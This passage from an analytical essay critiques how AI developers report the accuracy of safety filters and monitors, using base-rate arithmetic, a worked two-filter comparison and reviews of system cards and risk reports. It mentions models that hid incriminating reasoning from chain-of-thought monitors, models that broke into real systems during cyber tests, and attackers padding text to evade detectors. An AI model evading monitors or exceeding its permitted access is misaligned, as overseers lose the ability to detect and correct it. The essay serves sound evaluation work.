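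The study's list is weaker on labels and undetected harm. On labels, it covers only how researchers labelled unsuccessful attacks. It has no equivalent of item 7, since the attacks in a benchmark are known in advance. Its suggested attack rates of 1% to 10% are far too high for many harms. By the study's calculation, the logistic regression's precision at a rate of 0.1% would be 0.4%, or about 250 false alarms for each attack caught.

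The checklist agrees with guidance that weather services have had for decades. *Recommendations on the verification of local weather forecasts* (Nurmi, 2003) advises the national services that belong to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to compare their forecasts with several references that need no skill, including the long-run average and persistence (forecasting no change). Persistence is usually the harder of the two to beat for forecasts up to about two days ahead. Nurmi also recommends breaking results down by season, place and severity, and testing for significance, particularly for severe weather, because small samples easily lead to wrong conclusions.

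The guidance also suggests scoring each stage of a forecast separately. Nurmi asked services to compare the weather model's raw output, the statistically corrected version and the forecast that the public received, to see whether each step improved on the last. An AI company could likewise compare the main model alone, the model with its filter, and the whole system including human review, because a good final result might hide a filter that contributes nothing.

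Nurmi's general guidelines also recommend that services check how well their observations represent the weather, but they don't require an estimate of unobserved events. Forecasters who predict a dry day usually find out whether it rained, but a safety team rarely finds out what its filter missed, so it needs item 7. Weather also doesn't change in response to the forecast, whereas attackers may learn how a filter works and write text that evades it.

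### A worked report on two filters

Suppose a team is choosing between the filter in the running example and a stricter one with a hit rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.01%. It tests both on 500 harmful messages, some written by testers and some confirmed from user complaints. It then runs both on a million live messages and has people check every message that either filter flags. The first filter flags everything the stricter one does, so they check 5,090 messages in total. They also check 30,000 random messages that neither filter flagged and find nothing harmful.

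| | Running filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hits and misses on the 500 test messages | 450 and 50 | 300 and 200 |
| Hit rate, with 95% interval | 90% (87% to 92%) | 60% (56% to 64%) |
| Hits and false alarms in a million live messages | 90 and 5,000 | 60 and 100 |
| False positive rate, with 95% interval | 0.5% (0.49% to 0.51%) | 0.01% (0.008% to 0.012%) |
| Precision in live traffic, with 95% interval | 1.8% (1.4% to 2.2%) | 37.5% (30% to 45%) |
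| Precision at a base rate of 0.1% | 15% | 86% |
| Precision at a base rate of 0.001% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| False alarms per hit at base rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% | 5.6, 56 and 556 | 0.17, 1.7 and 17 |
| F1 | 0.035 | 0.46 |
| Heidke skill score, against the same number of random flags | 0.034 | 0.46 |
| Peirce skill score, against random flags | 0.895 | 0.60 |
| Lowest hit rate that fits the check of unflagged messages | 47% | 32% |

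Calculating F1 and the two skill scores requires the number of misses in live traffic, which the team has to estimate from the test. If the running filter catches 90% of harmful messages and found 90, there were about 100. The stricter filter caught 60 at a hit rate of 60%, which also gives 100. The matching estimates are mildly reassuring, but they would also match if both filters had lower hit rates on live traffic by the same proportion.

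The last row shows how large that error could be. After finding no harm in 30,000 unflagged messages, the team can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.01% of such messages are harmful. There could therefore be up to 100 harmful messages that both filters missed, which would bring the total to 190. The interval of 87% to 92% for the running filter's hit rate therefore applies only to messages like those in the test.

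The running filter has the higher Peirce score, while the stricter one does better on precision, F1 and the Heidke score. These measures give different weight to an extra hit. The running filter catches 30 more harmful messages but raises 4,900 more false alarms, or about 163 for each extra hit. In the Peirce score, the extra hits add 0.30 and the extra false alarms subtract only 0.005. In F1, the extra false alarms lower the score by more than the extra hits raise it.

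Which filter suits the team depends on what happens after a flag. Take the costs from the earlier example, in which a review costs 1 unit, a wrongful block 20 and a miss 1,000, and assume that reviewers are always right and act in time. The total costs per million messages are:

| What happens to flagged messages | Running filter | Stricter filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system blocks them automatically | 110,000 | 42,000 | 100,000 |
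| A reviewer checks them | 15,090 | 40,160 | 100,000 |

The stricter filter is better for automatic blocking, because the running filter would block 5,000 harmless messages and do more damage than having no filter. The running filter is much better as a first screen before further checks, because a false alarm leads to only one review, while later checks can't catch a harmful message that the first screen lets through.

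### OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports each model's "not_unsafe" score, the share of its outputs that OpenAI's policies allow, for each category of harm. OpenAI ran these tests on the models without their filters, so the scores don't measure how well the filters work. The card does meet much of item 2, since it explains that OpenAI built the tests around conversations that earlier models had handled badly and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

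The difference is very large for sexual content. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series, scored 0.948 on the difficult test prompts, so it failed on about 5% of them. The same card forecasts a failure rate of about 0.07% in ordinary traffic, based on replayed conversations. Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the difficult prompts, but the card forecasts that violations in ordinary traffic will rise from 0.05% to 0.07%.

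The table of scores doesn't give the number of prompts or any intervals, but readers can sometimes work out the number from the scores. All seven models' extremism scores (1.000, 0.981, 0.962 and 0.925) are consistent with a test of 53 prompts. If there were 53, Sol's 0.962 means two failures, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 0.99. The fall from 1.000 for GPT-5.4 to 0.925 for GPT-5.5 would be four failures, which could easily be chance.

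The traffic forecasts are more informative because they give absolute rates and compare them with the previous model's. OpenAI also says that the labels came from an automated grader and may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It tested for changes at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so roughly one category in ten would seem to have changed even if none had.

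The card's introduction states that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. The safeguards could be stopping ten times as many attacks, or the increase could be mostly false alarms from a lower threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards may hinder harmless users, but the increase is hard to interpret without their precision, the share of blocked activity that was actually harmful.

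The later card for GPT-6 Astra renames the measure "safe completion rate" and repeats the warning about difficult prompts. It improves on the older table in one respect by giving 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help. Half of these prompts, according to the card, came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in training. In another test, Astra never attacked targets that OpenAI had planted to tempt it. OpenAI warns that this doesn't show the model would respect every boundary in real use, which is the right caution for item 7. Putting an upper limit from the rule of three beside each zero count would make the warning more precise.

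OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary published with that card, is easier to misread. It reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, but doesn't say how many flags either model received. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought, and Astra's are less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many true flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better behaved, including tests that count what it did, but the halving is weak evidence without the monitor's hit rate for each model.

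### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model does something a well-informed person would find clearly objectionable. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of the models, and covers evaluations of that monitoring and its limitations. The report states its main claims as verbal likelihoods, for example that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Verbal likelihoods may be reasonable for an event that nobody has observed, but readers can't check them against a count or compare them with next year's.

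In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Doubt about whether an assessment would catch a problem considerably weakens the evidence from a reassuring result. Suppose an assessment would be reassuring 95% of the time if the risk were low, and 70% of the time if it were high. A reassuring result would then reduce the odds of high risk by only about a quarter. A report can address this by estimating the hit rate of its methods, which is how often they would catch the problem if it existed.

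Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples missing from the public version, some of which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The blogger thezvi gives a more specific reason for doubt in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during some cybersecurity tests and broke into real systems, but the company discovered this only when it searched its old records after similar events at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth.

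Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the size of each stage and the earlier miss. But the hit rate was tested on only four known incidents, so its 95% interval extends down to about 51%. All four came from tests built by the same outside company, so the search might do worse on other kinds of incidents.

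Checking a random sample of the transcripts that the first scan rejected wouldn't rule out missed incidents. Even if people read 300,000 of them and found nothing, up to about 4,700 of the 472 million could still contain an incident. Because incidents are so rare, Anthropic would learn more by planting several kinds of realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search found.

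### Reports on guard models

The Bielik Guard paper by Wróbel and colleagues is stronger than most on precision because it includes a field test on real Polish prompts. It also supplies most of items 2, 4 and 6. But the precision of 78% is based on only 85 flags, so its 95% interval is wide, from 68% to 85%.

The largest gap is item 7. Labelling even a small sample of the prompts that Bielik Guard did not flag would have helped. If people had labelled 300 of the roughly 2,900 unflagged prompts and found none harmful, Bielik Guard could have missed at most about 29 harmful prompts, so its hit rate would have been at least 69%.

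Evaluations of agent monitors tend to have different gaps. The hijacked-agent study audited eleven of them. Only the evaluation of LlamaFirewall, Meta's system of guardrails for agents, reported the hit rate at a false positive rate as low as 1%. Only one of the eleven tested the monitor against attackers who adapt to it, and another reported no quantitative results.

### What developers withhold

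Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. As the padding experiment shows, an attacker who learned that a detector relied on the length of the text could try to evade it by adding more. If a developer published a hit rate of 40% for one kind of request, attackers would know where to concentrate. Test cases taken from real conversations may also contain private information, and descriptions of how a company builds its monitors could help its competitors.

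In a related case, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. But METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

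Developers could do the same with the checklist by marking an item "measured but withheld". Readers would then know the number exists, and an outside reviewer could confirm it supports the developer's conclusions.

Most of the items would give attackers little help. The false positive rate, precision, false alarms per hit, sample sizes and source of the labels help readers judge how a filter treats ordinary users without showing attackers how to get past it. The sensitive items are the hit rates for narrow categories and descriptions of the cases the filter missed. A developer could publish the hit rate for a broad category, give the lowest rate without naming the category, or wait to publish until it has fixed the weakness.

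The risk also depends on how the filter responds. If it blocks messages, attackers can estimate its hit rate by trying many requests, so they learn little from a published average. Attackers get no such feedback from a filter that silently sends messages to reviewers, so the case for withholding the details is stronger.

A developer could let outsiders calculate their own metrics without showing them any conversations. The hijacked-agent study could release its code, derived data and every monitor call with its score because it used public benchmarks and had no users to protect. A company could instead publish a file with one line per test case, listing the filter's score, the label, the broad category of harm and the case's sampling weight. Outsiders could then draw the ROC curve, try another threshold or convert the results to a different base rate.
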